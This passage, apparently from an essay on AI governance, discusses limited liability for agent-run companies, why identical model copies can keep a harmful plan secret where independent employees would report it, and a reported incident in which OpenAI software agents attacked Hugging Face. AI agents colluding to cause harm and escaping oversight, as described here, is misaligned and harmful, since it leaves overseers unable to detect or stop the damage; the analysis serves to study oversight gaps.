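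Under this argument, software agents would have something to lose, which they now lack, but it works only if the A-corp owns enough. Suppose an A-corp with £100,000 could gain £30,000 from an action that has a 10% chance of causing £5 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000, but the A-corp can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only £10,000, which is less than the gain. It would need more than £300,000 at stake for its expected loss to exceed the gain. Ordinary small companies create the same problem, but their managers may also fear for their careers or their freedom. The third step is also a poor defence against rare disasters, since a badly run A-corp goes bankrupt only after the harm has happened.

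A firm's staff are part of how outsiders oversee it. An employee can refuse an order, tell a regulator or give evidence in court, and anyone planning a fraud has to worry about each person who knows. If *n* people know, and each has a separate chance *r* of reporting it,

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plan, it would stay secret less than one time in a thousand. Real employees are less independent, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole department. But copies of one model could behave almost identically, so that either all of them would report a given plan or none would. In that case, if there is a 1% chance that the model would report the plan, 700 copies would keep it secret 99% of the time.

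About 500 of the software agents in the Hugging Face case didn't join the attack. If any of them tried to warn someone, the warning evidently didn't help in time. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company realised only on 20 July that its software agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

A group of software agents divides work as a firm does, but it lacks the separate people on whom much of a firm's oversight depends. Developers could partly make up for this by training agents to refuse harmful instructions and report them to a person. Copying would then help, because every copy would have the same training. But someone would have to read the reports. If agents handle 10,000 invoices a month and wrongly report 1% of them, the clerk who reads the reports gets 100 false alarms a month, and she may stop taking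 reports seriously before a real one arrives.
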